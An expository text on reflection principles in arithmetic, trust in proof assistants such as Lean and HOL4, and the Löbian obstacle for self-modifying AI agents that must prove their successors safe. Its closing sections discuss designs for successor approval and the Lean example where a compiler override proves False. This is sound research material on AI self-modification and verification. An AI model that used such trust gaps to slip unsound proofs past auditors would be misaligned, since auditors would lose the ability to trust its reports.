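A truth predicate for ZFC is no more useful. The same kind of recursion defines truth for sentences about sets when the quantifiers range over Werner's trees instead of numbers. An existing Lean library covers true arithmetic, models of set theory, the consistency of ZFC and Tarski's theorem.

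Tarski's argument does apply to Lean's own language. If Lean could define a predicate T such that T(code of P) was provably equivalent to P for every Lean proposition P, we could form "not Sat(x, x)" as before and derive a contradiction. Lean can define truth for only part of its language at a time, much as PA has only partial truth predicates. For each n, Lean can build a model of its own theory restricted to n universes and define truth in that model, but no single definition covers all the universes.

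A truth predicate for the whole language would therefore be a real addition, though its effect would again depend on the axioms. If we added only the equivalences for propositions that don't contain the new predicate, Lean would prove nothing new in its original language, because any proof would use finitely many equivalences and we could replace the predicate with a formula that satisfies them, as with TB. If we also added axioms strong enough to show that everything Lean proves is true, Lean could prove the consistency of its original theory. `#print axioms` would list the added axioms, and a reader would have to decide whether to accept them.

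## Adding reflection principles

Most people who rely on Peano arithmetic (PA) also believe that PA is consistent and that its theorems are true. If PA is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency, but we can add that claim as a new axiom. Logicians call axioms of this kind reflection principles. Adding one makes new theorems provable. The enlarged theory cannot prove its own soundness either, so we can add another principle for that theory, and so on. Repeating this in the right way can make every true sentence of arithmetic provable, though it does not help anyone discover which sentences are true.

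### Adding a consistency sentence

Let S be PA with Con(PA) as an extra axiom. One new theorem is about the program that loops forever if its input encodes a PA proof of 0 = 1 and otherwise halts at once. S proves that this program halts on every input, which PA cannot prove if PA is consistent.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem also applies to S, so if S is consistent, it does not prove Con(S). Con(PA) rules out contradictions derived from PA's axioms alone, but a proof in S can also use Con(PA) as a premise. If such a proof reached a contradiction, PA would refute Con(PA). PA's consistency does not rule this out, because a consistent theory can prove a false sentence about its own proofs, as ZFC + ¬Con(ZFC) does. We need to add Con(S) as an axiom to rule it out.

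### Local, uniform and global reflection

Con(T) is the weakest of four principles that logicians commonly add to a theory T. When T is PA, each principle in this table lets PA prove a theorem that the one above it does not.

| Principle | What we add to T | A new theorem when T is PA |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Con(T) | the program above halts on every input |
| Local reflection | Prov(φ) → φ, for each sentence φ | Con(S) |
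| Uniform reflection | "for every n, if T proves φ(n), then φ(n)", for each formula φ(x) | Goodstein's theorem |
| Global reflection | "every sentence T proves is true", with compositional axioms for truth | Con(PA + uniform reflection for PA) |

Con(T) gives Prov(φ) → φ for every Π1 sentence φ, because the Π1 theorems of a consistent theory are true. Local reflection extends this to all sentences. Its axiom for 0 = 1 is equivalent to Con(T). For PA, another axiom is "if PA proves that PA is inconsistent, then PA is inconsistent". Together with Con(PA), this implies that PA does not refute Con(PA), which means S is consistent.

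By Löb's theorem, T proves the reflection axiom for φ only if it already proves φ. A consistent T therefore does not prove the axiom for 0 = 1, so it cannot prove local reflection or either of the stronger principles. CT, the theory of truth with full induction, proves global reflection for PA but not for CT itself.

Uniform reflection covers infinitely many sentences at once. Kolmakov (2019), in *Local reflection, definable elements and 1-provability*, gives an equivalent version: if T proves φ(n) for every number n, then φ(n) holds for every n. For example, PA proves for each starting number that the Goodstein sequence reaches 0. There is a systematic way to write these proofs, so PA can also prove that it has one for every starting number. Uniform reflection then gives Goodstein's theorem, which says that the sequence reaches 0 for every starting number.

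Adding local reflection to PA is not enough to prove Goodstein's theorem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Proof Theory* explains that each local reflection axiom for a theory T follows from T and true Π1 sentences. The axiom for a sentence φ is "if T proves φ, then φ". If T proves φ, then T also proves the axiom. If T does not prove φ, the axiom follows from the true Π1 sentence "T does not prove φ". PA does not prove Goodstein's theorem even with every true Π1 sentence added as an axiom.

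Uniform reflection resembles the ω-rule, which lets us infer "φ(x) for every x" from the infinitely many premises φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on. No checker could check infinitely many premises, but with uniform reflection it only has to check a single finite proof that every premise is provable. *Reducing ω-model reflection to iterated syntactic reflection* (2021) credits the comparison to the logician Ulf Schmerl.

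Uniform reflection gives ordinary induction in the same way. For any particular n, a theory with very little induction can prove "if φ(0) holds, and φ(x) implies φ(x + 1) for every x, then φ(n) holds" by using the second assumption n times. Since the theory can prove that it has all these proofs, adding uniform reflection gives the induction axiom for φ. Georg Kreisel and Azriel Lévy showed in 1968 that adding uniform reflection to a suitable weak theory gives exactly PA. *Predicativity through transfinite reflection* (2014) describes extensions of their result to fragments of PA.

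Global reflection is a single sentence, but it needs axioms for the truth predicate. Without them, we could satisfy it by counting every sentence as true. The theory TB, which has only the equivalences "T(φ) if and only if φ", proves each compositional clause only for individual sentences. Adding uniform reflection over TB lets us prove the clauses for all sentences. *Reflecting on believability* discusses a deflationist argument, based on this result, that the equivalences and reflection together are enough to characterize truth.

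Over CT⁻, which has compositional axioms for truth but no induction for formulas containing the truth predicate, global reflection for PA gives the same theory as CT0. It implies uniform reflection for PA, because T(φ(n)) is equivalent to φ(n). It also implies that every axiom of uniform reflection is true. If PA with these new axioms proves ψ, then PA alone proves "if the new axioms used in the proof hold, then ψ". By global reflection, this conditional is true. The axioms it mentions are also true, so ψ is true. This gives global reflection for the larger theory, and we can repeat the argument.

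Kotlarski showed that every arithmetical theorem provable with global reflection can also be proved with some finite number of rounds of uniform reflection. Logicians use "ω rounds" to mean that any finite number of rounds is allowed, because ω is the first ordinal after all the finite ones. *Reflection algebras and conservation results for theories of iterated truth* (2019) gives a new proof of Kotlarski's result.

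### Continuing past the finite stages

We can build a sequence of theories that starts with T₀ = PA, where each later theory adds an axiom stating that the one before is consistent. So T₁ = T₀ + Con(T₀), T₂ = T₁ + Con(T₁), and so on. Let Tω contain the axioms of all these theories. It proves Con(Tₙ) for every n, but if it is consistent, it does not prove Con(Tω). We can add Con(Tω) to get Tω₊₁, and continue through ω + 2, ω·2, ω² and beyond. We can do the same with local or uniform reflection in place of consistency.

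To write Con(Tω) as a sentence of arithmetic, we need a program that lists Tω's axioms, and that program needs a finite code for ω. Stephen Kleene devised a system of such codes, called notations. The number 1 is the notation for 0. If a is a notation for an ordinal, 2ᵃ is a notation for the next ordinal, so 1, 2, 3 and 4 have the notations 2, 4, 16 and 65,536. If e is the code of a program that lists notations for larger and larger ordinals, 3 × 5ᵉ is a notation for their limit. The ordinal ω has infinitely many notations, because infinitely many programs list the notations for the finite ordinals.

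In 1939, Turing proved that for every true Π1 sentence there is a notation for ω + 1 whose theory, built by adding consistency axioms to PA, proves the sentence. This doesn't help us find out whether a Π1 sentence is true, because Turing constructs the notation from the sentence so that it denotes ω + 1 only if the sentence is true. To know that the notation is valid, we would already have to know that the sentence is true.

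Suppose that Goldbach's conjecture is true, and consider a program that prints PA's axioms one at a time. After each axiom, it tests the next even number above 2, and if that number is not the sum of two primes, it prints 0 = 1 as a further axiom. Since the conjecture is true, the program prints only PA's axioms. But PA can prove that if the conjecture is false, the printed axioms are inconsistent. Adding the axiom "the axioms this program prints are consistent" to PA therefore lets us derive Goldbach's conjecture. Someone who knows that the conjecture is true can read the new axiom as another way of expressing Con(PA), but trusting PA gives nobody else a reason to accept it.

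Turing's proof defines the notation for ω with a program that tests the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. The program prints the notation for n as long as every number up to n has passed. After a failure, it prints 2^(3 × 5ᵉ), where e is its own code. Tω would then include the next theory, Tω₊₁, which has Con(Tω) as an axiom. Tω would therefore prove its own consistency, so it would be inconsistent. PA proves that if any number fails, Tω is inconsistent, so Tω₊₁ can prove from Con(Tω) that every number passes. The infinitely many earlier consistency axioms contribute nothing to the proof, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out.

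### Feferman's theorem

Repeatedly adding local reflection does not prove every true Π2 sentence, although Turing hoped it would. For example, it never proves Goodstein's theorem. However far we continue and whatever notations we choose, the new axioms follow from PA and true Π1 sentences, which together do not prove the theorem.

Solomon Feferman proved in 1962 that uniform reflection is much stronger. For every true sentence of arithmetic, there is a notation along which repeated uniform reflection over PA proves it. His proof uses the fact that the ω-rule is enough to prove every arithmetical truth. Proofs that use the ω-rule are infinite, but he showed that uniform reflection along a carefully chosen notation can imitate them.

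*Feferman's completeness theorem* (Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger, 2024) gives simpler proofs, one of which replaces notations with orderings that a program can compute. For any sentence φ, the paper constructs an ordering of numbers that has an infinite descending sequence exactly when φ is false. An example of Kreisel's does this for a Π1 sentence. If every number passes the test, the ordering is the usual 0, 1, 2, …. If k is the first number that fails, the numbers up to k come first in their usual order, followed by all the larger numbers in reverse, so k + 1, k + 2, k + 3, … is an infinite descending sequence.

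PA can prove φ if we add induction along this ordering: if a property holds at each point whenever it holds at all earlier points, then it holds at every point. Repeated uniform reflection supplies this induction. Suppose that, for every point c below b, an earlier theory proves induction up to c. Reflection lets us conclude that induction holds up to every such c, and therefore up to b. Löb's theorem lets PA itself carry out this argument for the whole ordering.

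Feferman's proof gave ω^(ω^(ω+1)) as an upper bound on the ordinals needed. Pakhomov and colleagues lowered it to ω^ω and showed that no smaller bound works for all sentences. They also found that the length required depends on the form of the sentence. A Π3 sentence has the form "for every a there is a b such that for every c, the three pass a mechanical test", and a Π5 sentence has two more quantifiers. If we use computable orderings instead of Kleene's notations, length ω + 1 is enough for every true Π3 sentence, and ω² + 1 is enough for every true Π5 sentence. Some true Π2 sentences need a length greater than ω.

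### Why this is not a way to find truths

In *Automatic structures and the problem of natural well-orderings*, Beklemishev and Pakhomov (2024) quote Turing's judgement that his completeness theorem was "of no value". He explained that one could use it to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, if that theorem was true, but only by assuming it in the choice of notation. An AI system that offered a proof of Goldbach's conjecture from Turing's version of Tω₊₁ would also have to show that the program in the notation lists 1, 2, 4, 16 and so on forever, and showing this would already prove the conjecture.

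Mistaking a number for an ordinal notation can produce an inconsistent theory. Suppose the first thing a program prints is 2^(3 × 5ᵉ), where e is the program's own code. Then 3 × 5ᵉ is not a notation for any ordinal, but the same definition still assigns it a theory. That theory is inconsistent because it proves its own consistency.

No program can list exactly the correct notations. If one could, we could search the proofs in all the corresponding theories. By Feferman's theorem, the search would find every true sentence of arithmetic, and it would find no false ones because theories with correct notations are sound. We could then decide whether any sentence was true by waiting for it or its negation to appear. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem rules out such a procedure.

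According to *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021), some ways of choosing a single notation for each ordinal in advance give a sequence of theories that together prove every arithmetical truth. But identifying such a choice is harder than identifying the arithmetical truths themselves.

Logicians use iterated reflection to compare theories, with notations that seem natural, such as the standard one for the ordinals below ε₀, the limit of ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on. With such notations, the stage at which a theorem appears is a reasonable measure of its strength. But if a program can recognize the chosen notations, all the stages together form one theory with a computable list of axioms, and Gödel's theorem applies to it.

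Nobody has a general definition of a natural notation. Beklemishev and Pakhomov describe a version of Kreisel's trick in which a computer can compare two elements in only slightly more than linear time, so requiring fast comparison does not exclude the trick. They also tried requiring that finite automata, which are very simple machines, can do the comparison, but concluded that this did not solve the problem either.

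### Does accepting a theory commit us to its soundness?

The usual reason for adding a reflection principle is that we were already committed to it. The idea is that anyone who accepts a theory's axioms is also committed to certain statements the axioms do not prove, such as the theory's consistency. Walter Dean calls this the implicit commitment thesis and criticizes it.

The most familiar argument uses truth. If we believe PA's axioms, we believe that they are true, and the rules of inference preserve truth, so every theorem is true. Brauer (2022), in *In Defense of the Implicit Commitment Thesis*, raises two objections. The argument depends on axioms for truth that philosophers dispute. It also does not show that accepting PA alone commits anyone to reflection, because PA together with those axioms is a stronger theory that proves reflection outright.

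Brauer bases his own argument on mathematical certainty, meaning that there are no mathematical grounds for doubt. Suppose we are certain of T's axioms but have grounds to doubt the local reflection axiom "if T proves φ, then φ". Then there must be a plausible scenario in which T proves φ but φ fails. At least one of T's axioms would also fail in that scenario, which contradicts our certainty. So we are entitled to be certain of every local reflection axiom too.

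He offers Robinson arithmetic as an example of a theory we can be certain of. Few people would claim the same certainty for inaccessible cardinals, but a similar argument works for degrees of confidence. Reflection holds whenever the axioms are true, so a person who is 95% confident that the axioms are true should be at least 95% confident in reflection.

Łełyk and Nicolai (2023), in *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting*, avoid both truth and certainty. They develop an approach from their earlier paper, *A theory of implicit commitment* (2022), which assumes two principles:

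- If a weak theory proves that a fast program turns every proof in T into a proof in U, then anyone who accepts U has all the commitments of someone who accepts T.
- If a weak theory proves that φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on are all axioms of T, then anyone who accepts T is committed to "φ(x) for every x".

Together, these principles commit anyone who accepts PA to uniform reflection. For a given formula φ(x), we can add to PA every sentence of the form "if p encodes a PA proof of φ(n), then φ(n)", where p and n are particular numbers. PA already proves each of these sentences, so a program can turn proofs from the longer list of axioms into PA proofs. The second principle commits anyone who accepts the longer list to the general claim that for all p and n, if p encodes a PA proof of φ(n), then φ(n). The first principle extends this commitment to anyone who accepts PA.

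A critic could reject either principle. The second infers a general statement from the fact that all its instances are axioms, which is already a limited form of reflection. The first treats two lists of axioms as interchangeable, but Brauer argues that we may be justified in accepting a theory under one description and not another. For example, a person can accept PA without accepting that whatever the program that tests Goldbach's conjecture prints is consistent. Łełyk and Nicolai's first principle does not apply here, because the weak theory would have to prove that the program never prints 0 = 1.

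Dean's objection is that some coherent views of mathematics justify a particular theory and nothing stronger. He gives two examples:

- William Tait argued that finitism, which avoids reasoning about infinite collections, justifies exactly the theorems of primitive recursive arithmetic, a theory weaker than PA.
- Daniel Isaacson argued that PA contains exactly the truths we can recognize from our understanding of the natural numbers alone, and that going further requires other concepts.

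If either view is tenable, a person can accept the theory it justifies without any commitment to reflection.

Brauer replies that Tait's finitist cannot recognize any description of primitive recursive arithmetic as a list of things they accept. They can accept each proof individually, but have no general belief about the theory that reflection could make explicit. Brauer concedes that Isaacson's view defeats the fully general thesis, but thinks that a weaker version survives and is enough to explain why people like us are justified in believing reflection principles. Another reply, in *The implicit commitment of arithmetical theories and its semantic core*, is that accepting a theory commits us only to a fixed set of minimal soundness requirements, which both views can accommodate.

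Whether someone who accepts Lean's theory T should also accept reflection for T depends on what "accept" means. A mathematician who believes T's axioms are true has good reason to accept reflection for T. Someone who uses Lean only because they think T is consistent can accept Con(T), and so reflection for Π1 sentences, but has no reason to believe every Π2 sentence T proves.

### Reflection over an unsound theory

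Adding reflection for a consistent theory can still produce false theorems if the theory has a false axiom. Let U be PA with the added axiom "ZFC is inconsistent". If ZFC is consistent, U is consistent too, but its extra axiom is false. PA proves that U proves this axiom, so someone who accepts PA and adds local reflection for U can derive that ZFC is inconsistent, which is false and which PA alone does not prove.

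In other cases, reflection leads to a contradiction. Let W be PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent". If PA is consistent, so is W, and Con(W) is true. But W includes all of PA's axioms, so Con(W) implies Con(PA), which contradicts W's extra axiom. Adding the true sentence Con(W) to W therefore makes it inconsistent. Someone who mistakenly accepts an unsound theory could follow the commitment argument carefully and still reach either result.

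### Extending the theory behind a proof assistant

Lean can already define truth for arithmetic, so we could add reflection for all arithmetical sentences in one declaration. Suppose `LeanProves a` means that Lean's theory, with its three standard axioms, derives the arithmetical formula `a`. `Holds` is the definition of truth from the previous section.

```lean
axiom reflection (a : Fml) (v : Nat → Nat) :
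    LeanProves a → Holds a v
```

With this axiom, Lean could prove that its original theory is consistent. `LeanProves` has to refer to that original theory. If it referred to the theory with the new axiom included, that theory would prove its own consistency and would therefore be inconsistent.

We could instead assume larger infinite sets. Lean already has an infinite sequence of universes, so a useful new universe would have to contain them all. A weaker assumption is enough in set theory, where Lean's theory corresponds to ZFC plus the axiom "there are at least n inaccessible cardinals" for each n. We can replace those axioms with the single sentence "there are infinitely many inaccessible cardinals".

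We can use this sentence to prove reflection for Lean's arithmetical theorems. The models V(κ) used to show that the list is consistent contain all the natural numbers, so any sentence of arithmetic derived from the list is true. We can then repeat the argument with the reflection principle as an additional axiom, because it is also true in these models.

The converse fails if Lean's theory with the reflection axiom is consistent. If that theory proved that there are infinitely many inaccessible cardinals, it would also prove its own consistency, which would make it inconsistent. Reflection is therefore a weaker assumption than the existence of those cardinals.

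Enayat found a similar gap for ZFC. Compositional truth with the axiom "all theorems of ZFC are true" proves the same sentences about sets as finitely many rounds of reflection over ZFC. Assuming that some V(α) is a model of ZF, the corresponding theory over ZF does not prove that such a model exists. The existence of an inaccessible cardinal implies that one does.

*Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) uses a large cardinal assumption to add reflection to HOL4, a proof assistant for higher-order logic. It builds on a formal copy of the logic inside HOL4, for which Kumar and others had already proved that every provable formula is true in all models. Fallenstein and Kumar constructed a model that gives each formula in the copy the same meaning as the corresponding HOL4 formula, and wrote a program that proves this match in HOL4 for each formula. If φ is provable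 in the copy, then it is true in the model, and the match lets HOL4 conclude φ itself.

The model requires a type large enough to serve as a universe of sets. Fallenstein and Kumar assume that one exists, which amounts to assuming an inaccessible cardinal. This is much more than is needed to prove higher-order logic consistent, since ZFC can already do that. The model cannot contain the large type itself, so the copy cannot use the same assumption to justify reflection again. This is a problem for a program that repeatedly replaces itself with a new version, because each version may need to reason about the proofs that the next one will rely on. To allow repeated reflection, Fallenstein and Kumar assume an infinite hierarchy of large cardinals.

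Each of these additions lets the checker certify more theorems only because its users assume more. Anyone who believes Lean's existing axioms has a reason to accept the reflection axiom, but larger cardinals need a separate argument about which sets exist. An auditor who runs `#print axioms` would see the reflection axiom listed for every theorem that depended on it, but would not see a new universe built into the kernel's rules.

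## Relying on a proof without rechecking it

An AI system that has found a proof of φ can hand over that proof or a proof that some proof of φ exists. A person who relies on Peano arithmetic (PA) or on Lean's theory can use the proof of φ without adding any axioms. To conclude φ from the proof that a proof exists, they generally need a reflection principle.

### A proof and a report of a proof

Let T be a theory such as PA. For each number p and each sentence φ, T proves "if p is a proof of φ, then φ". *On Explicit Reflection in Theorem Proving and Formal Verification* (Artemov, 1999) calls this explicit reflection and describes an algorithm that writes a proof of this statement in T. If a proof checker accepts p as a proof of φ, the proof in T uses p to derive φ. Otherwise, the proof in T shows by calculation that p is not a proof of φ.

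The algorithm needs a particular p to check. Putting "for every p" in front of the conditional gives a sentence equivalent to "if φ has a proof, then φ". By Löb's theorem, T proves that sentence only if it already proves φ.

A consistent theory can prove that a proof exists when none does. PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent" is one such theory. Artemov gives a more realistic example, in which someone uses set theory to show that PA proves a sentence F, without writing out the PA proof. To conclude that PA does prove F, we have to believe that set theory is at least 1-consistent, so that if it proves that a proof exists, one does. We wouldn't need this belief if we had the PA proof itself. Artemov argues that any account of what the verification assumed should include this belief.

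### Running a procedure instead of writing out the steps

*Metatheory and Reflection in Theorem Proving* (Harrison, 1995) distinguishes logical reflection, which adds axioms so that a theory proves more, from computational reflection, which only makes proofs more efficient. In computational reflection, we prove once that a procedure gives correct answers, then run it whenever we need an answer.

Suppose we want to prove that (t + 1)(t + 1) = t·t + 2t + 1 for every integer t. A step-by-step proof multiplies out the brackets and regroups the terms, citing the distributive, associative or commutative law each time. Alternatively, we can write a procedure that finds the coefficients of a polynomial, and prove that polynomials with the same coefficients always have the same value. In Lean, we start with a type of written expressions and a function that gives the value of an expression when x is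 t:

```lean
inductive Poly where
  | x
  | num (n : Int)
  | add (a b : Poly)
  | mul (a b : Poly)

def value : Poly → Int → Int
  | .x,       t => t
  | .num n,   _ => n
  | .add a b, t => value a t + value b t
  | .mul a b, t => value a t * value b t
```

A further function, `coeffs`, lists the coefficients, starting with the constant term. It turns x into [0, 1] and a number n into [n], adds and multiplies lists as we would add and multiply polynomials, and drops any zeros at the end. Leaving out the definition of `coeffs` and the proof of the correctness theorem, the rest looks like this:

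```lean
theorem correct (a b : Poly) (h : coeffs a = coeffs b) :
    ∀ t : Int, value a t = value b t

example (t : Int) :
    (t + 1) * (t + 1) = t * t + 2 * t + 1 :=
  correct
    (.mul (.add .x (.num 1)) (.add .x (.num 1)))
    (.add (.add (.mul .x .x) (.mul (.num 2) .x)) (.num 1))
    (by decide) t
```

The two long lines encode the two sides of the equation as expressions. The tactic `decide` runs `coeffs` on both and gets [1, 2, 1] each time, and `correct` then gives the equation for t. In practice another tactic would do the encoding. Nobody has to trust that tactic, because the kernel evaluates the encoded expressions and compares the results with the original goal.

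The saving is larger for larger problems. A step-by-step proof that multiplies out (t + 1)⁵⁰ cites the laws thousands of times, while the reflective proof contains two expressions and a reference to `correct`. The kernel still does the multiplication, but the proof doesn't have to list the steps. Harrison criticizes early advocates of reflection for treating each use of an algebra procedure as a single step, however long the procedure takes to run.

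Computational reflection does not make any new theorems provable. `correct` is an ordinary theorem, and the kernel's existing rules already cover the calculation, so the short proof is a proof in the original theory. Computational reflection also needs no truth predicate for the whole of Lean, since `value` only interprets polynomials.

Harrison also describes a more general version, in which the correctness theorem is "if the procedure accepts φ, then φ has a proof". Running the procedure then gives us the theorem "φ has a proof", and we need an extra rule to infer φ from it. If T is 1-consistent, every theorem of this form is true, so the rule adds no new theorems. If T is consistent but not 1-consistent, the rule can lead to a contradiction, as it does when T is PA plus the axiom "PA is inconsistent".

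### Trusting compiled code

Kernels are slow at running programs because they work from the definitions in the logic. Robert Boyer and J Moore faced this problem in 1981 with their prover NQTHM. A user could write a function that simplified formulas and prove that it never changed a formula's meaning, and NQTHM would then install a compiled version. One of them spent a day proving the correctness of a function that cancels equal terms in equations. But the proof was about whole numbers of any size, while the compiled code used machine integers that silently wrapped around when they grew too large, so Boyer and Moore wrote an addition function that stopped with an error instead. Harrison calls their approach careful but informal, because no formal proof connected the compiled code to the function in the logic.

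Lean's tactic `native_decide`, also written `decide +native`, makes a similar jump. It compiles the procedure, runs it as machine code and, if the answer is "true", adds that answer as an axiom. If the compiled code is right, the axiom is something that the kernel could in principle have worked out for itself, so the only gain is speed. If the compiled code is wrong, the axiom may be false, as in this example:

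```lean
def yes : Bool := true

@[implemented_by yes]
def no : Bool := false

theorem wrong : no = true := by native_decide

theorem oops : False := by
  have h : false = true := wrong
  cases h
```

The line beginning with `@` makes the compiler run `yes` wherever a program calls `no`. Programmers use this feature to replace a slow definition with a fast one, but Lean does not check that the two agree. Here they differ, and the result is a proof of a contradiction. `decide` uses the definition of `no`, so it would have rejected `wrong`.

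Trusting `native_decide` therefore means trusting the compiler and every such replacement in the libraries a proof uses. In *ofReduceBool and all that* (2025), a forum exchange with Srinivas, Carneiro objected that this meant trusting an unlimited set of compiler extensions. At the time, every proof that used the tactic showed the same axiom, `Lean.trustCompiler`, so the axiom was useful only as a sign that something needed attention. Outside checkers could not check these proofs because the kernel had to call the compiler during the check.

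In *Heads up*, Breitner (2026) announced a new design for `native_decide`, in which the tactic runs the computation itself and records the result as a separate axiom. The design arrived in Lean 4.29.0. According to The Lean Language Reference, these axioms have `_native` in their names, and Lean 4.35.0 removed the old machinery. An auditor can now see which calculations a proof takes from compiled code and repeat them another way. An AI-generated proof that uses `native_decide` will still fail in comparator if the auditor permits only Lean's three standard axioms.

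### Do theorem provers need reflection?

When Harrison wrote his survey, many researchers believed that LCF-style provers, which build every theorem from a few basic rules, would be hopelessly slow on large problems. He looked for evidence of this and found very little. One popular example was proving that two sums of the same n terms in different orders are equal. A verified procedure could sort both lists of terms and compare them in about n log n steps. But an ordinary HOL program that justifies each step with the basic rules can be written so that its running time grows at the same rate. It is slower by some constant factor, which may matter to users but seldom makes a feasible problem infeasible.

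He accepted that some theorems have no proof of a practical length, since Gödel's methods produce them, but the known examples were artificial. If an important one appeared, he thought it would be reasonable to add an axiom for that single case. Users spent far more time thinking of proofs than waiting for HOL to check them. Many of the fastest decision procedures relied on arrays and shared data structures in languages such as C, where proving a program correct is very hard. NQTHM was the only major practical prover that had used reflection, and its users rarely used the feature.

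Twenty years later, however, Fallenstein and Kumar cited a success for computational reflection. The formal proof of the four-colour theorem, which has a very large number of cases, relied on a library for it. Harrison's point about users' time is also weaker now that AI systems write the proofs. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was too large to compile on Buzzard's own machine, but it compiled on a larger one.

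Artemov's argument for explicit reflection is about assumptions, not speed. Suppose a prover's designers want to add a new rule, such as "from 'A and B', infer 'B and A'". They could prove that if "A and B" has a proof, then "B and A" has one too. Or they could write a program f and prove that whenever y is a proof of "A and B", f(y) is a proof of "B and A". The program would only have to add to y the few steps that split "A and B" and recombine its parts in the other order.

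Artemov proves that, with the program, an algorithm can translate every proof that uses the new rule into a proof in the old system, and that the old system can verify the algorithm. The rule therefore requires no further assumptions. Without the program, removing the rule from a proof depends on the system being right whenever it proves that a proof exists. No 1-consistent system proves this about itself, so designers who justify rules this way need a stronger theory to prove it, a still stronger one to prove the same about that theory, and so on. Artemov shows that a natural theory covering this whole series would include every true Π1 sentence, and no computer program could list its axioms.

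He therefore recommends that designers always supply the program. This is usually easy, because people normally show that a proof exists by explaining how to build it. The same advice applies to an AI system that proposes a shortcut. If the system supplies f, a user can run f and check the result with the ordinary kernel.

### The Löbian obstacle

Translation works when there is a proof to translate. A system that plans to rely on another system's future proofs does not have them yet. In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*. An agent "tiles" if it builds successors that keep some property of its own, such as its goal, and they do the same in turn. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* calls the difficulty they found the Löbian obstacle. It arises as follows:

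1. An agent takes an action only after finding a proof in T that the action is safe.
2. It considers building a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same theory T.
3. Building the successor is an action, so the agent needs a proof in T that every action the successor takes will be safe.
4. The successor may be faster or cleverer, and may face situations that the agent did not foresee. The agent cannot list the successor's actions in advance, so it has to argue from the successor's rule.
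5. From the successor's code, T proves "if the successor takes action b, then T proves that b is safe".
6. To conclude that b is safe, the agent also needs "if T proves that b is safe, then b is safe", for every b.

By Löb's theorem, T proves the sentence in the last step only for actions that it already proves safe. If T proved it for every action b, T would prove every action safe, including the dangerous ones.

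Despite this obstacle, every action the successor takes will be safe if T is sound, and a person who believes that T is sound can conclude this. The agent cannot use this argument because its rule lets it act only on proofs in T.

With explicit reflection, T can confirm the conclusion of any particular proof that the successor finds. But after reading Artemov's paper, one contributor to the forum discussion *AI reflection problem* pointed out that approving the successor requires trusting every proof it might ever find. That means putting "for every p" in front of the conditional, and Löb's theorem then applies again.

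### Successors that need less trust

The simplest way to avoid the obstacle is to build a successor with a narrower rule. Suppose the successor controls a car and moves forward only if a procedure D finds that the stopping distance is less than the gap ahead. If T proves "whenever D accepts a move, the move is safe", the agent can approve the successor without knowing which moves it will make or how it will choose them. This is computational reflection, with D in the role of `coeffs`. However, the successor has to pass up any safe move that D does not accept.

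The successor can also search for proofs from only some of T's axioms. Harrison notes that for any fixed number N, ZF set theory proves "if φ follows from the first N axioms of ZF, then φ". An agent that reasons in ZF could therefore approve a successor restricted to those N axioms without assuming anything new. But the successor is weaker than the agent, and anything it approves by the same method must be even weaker.

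Another option is to keep the part of the system that approves changes fixed. One design in the forum discussion has a program M that searches for proofs and a separate program O that acts in the world. M replaces O whenever it proves that a new version would do better, but never replaces itself. Fallenstein and Kumar describe a similar arrangement for an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file. Each update needs a proof that it is safe until the next update, and the system also checks that the update leaves the replacement mechanism unchanged. People then have to establish only once that the proof checker works and its theory can be trusted. This seems good enough for most software, but an agent built this way can never improve how it approves changes.

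Milawa, a theorem prover, lets users replace its proof checker once they have proved, using the current checker, that the new one accepts only sentences the current one could also prove. The forum discussion credits Wei Dai with a similar proposal for AI systems, in which an agent shows that its successor proves exactly the same theorems. Another contributor objected that this would let the agent copy its theorem prover but not its rule for deciding what to do. The objection is correct for an agent that acts only on proofs of safety. From the agreement between the two provers, the agent can infer that T proves the successor's actions safe, which it already knew, but it still cannot conclude that they are safe. Milawa avoids the problem because its designers decided in advance that agreement with the old checker was enough.

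### Paying with stronger axioms

An agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker theory than its own. In a sequence of theories starting with T₀, suppose each later theory adds a reflection principle for the one before. An agent that reasons in T₅ can prove that whatever T₄ proves is true, so it can approve a successor that reasons in T₄. That successor can approve one that reasons in T₃, and so on, until the fifth successor reasons in T₀, which has none of the added reflection principles.

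Fallenstein and Kumar's basic reflection principle for HOL4 has this limitation, because proofs in the trusted copy of the logic cannot use the inaccessible cardinal that justifies trusting it. To get round this they used "model polymorphism", which keeps count of the cardinals and the updates together. Write L(t) for the assumption that there are t inaccessible cardinals, each larger than the last, and S(t, v) for "version v stays safe through t updates". The system installs a new version v only if it receives a proof in higher-order logic of this statement:

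for every t, if L(t), then S(t, v).

With their tools, HOL4 proves that if such a proof exists, then for every t, L(t + 1) implies S(t, v). Trusting the proof therefore uses up one cardinal. Now consider the first version, v₀, and suppose that L(t + 1) holds. Any version v that v₀ installs satisfies S(t, v). Installing v was itself an update, so v₀ stays safe through t + 1 updates, provided that it behaves safely before the first one. The extra cardinal has paid for the extra update, and the result is:

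for every t, if L(t), then S(t, v₀).

This is what v₀ requires of its successors. A new version can therefore keep the same rule or change it, and the chain of versions can continue indefinitely.

To conclude that v₀ is safe through any number of updates, we have to assume that L(t) holds for every t. Fallenstein and Kumar note that it does in a model built from a Mahlo cardinal, an inaccessible cardinal with as many inaccessible cardinals below it as it has members. They describe the existence of a Mahlo cardinal as a much stronger assumption than necessary, though one that set theorists often make. People who reject large cardinals would have no reason to trust the updates, even if the file that must not be overwritten has nothing to do with infinite sets.

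Fallenstein and Kumar implemented the method with about 1,800 lines of code and 1,000 lines of supporting proof. They left its use in an actual self-modifying system for future work.

### Giving up certainty

Löb's theorem is about what a theory proves, so it does not directly limit an agent that is only 99% confident that its successor's proofs are reliable. Stuart Armstrong made this point in 2013, but *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) says he did not show that such an agent would tile. The paper sketches such results for agents that maximize expected utility under several versions of updateless decision theory, in which, roughly, an agent picks the policy that looked best before it made its observations.

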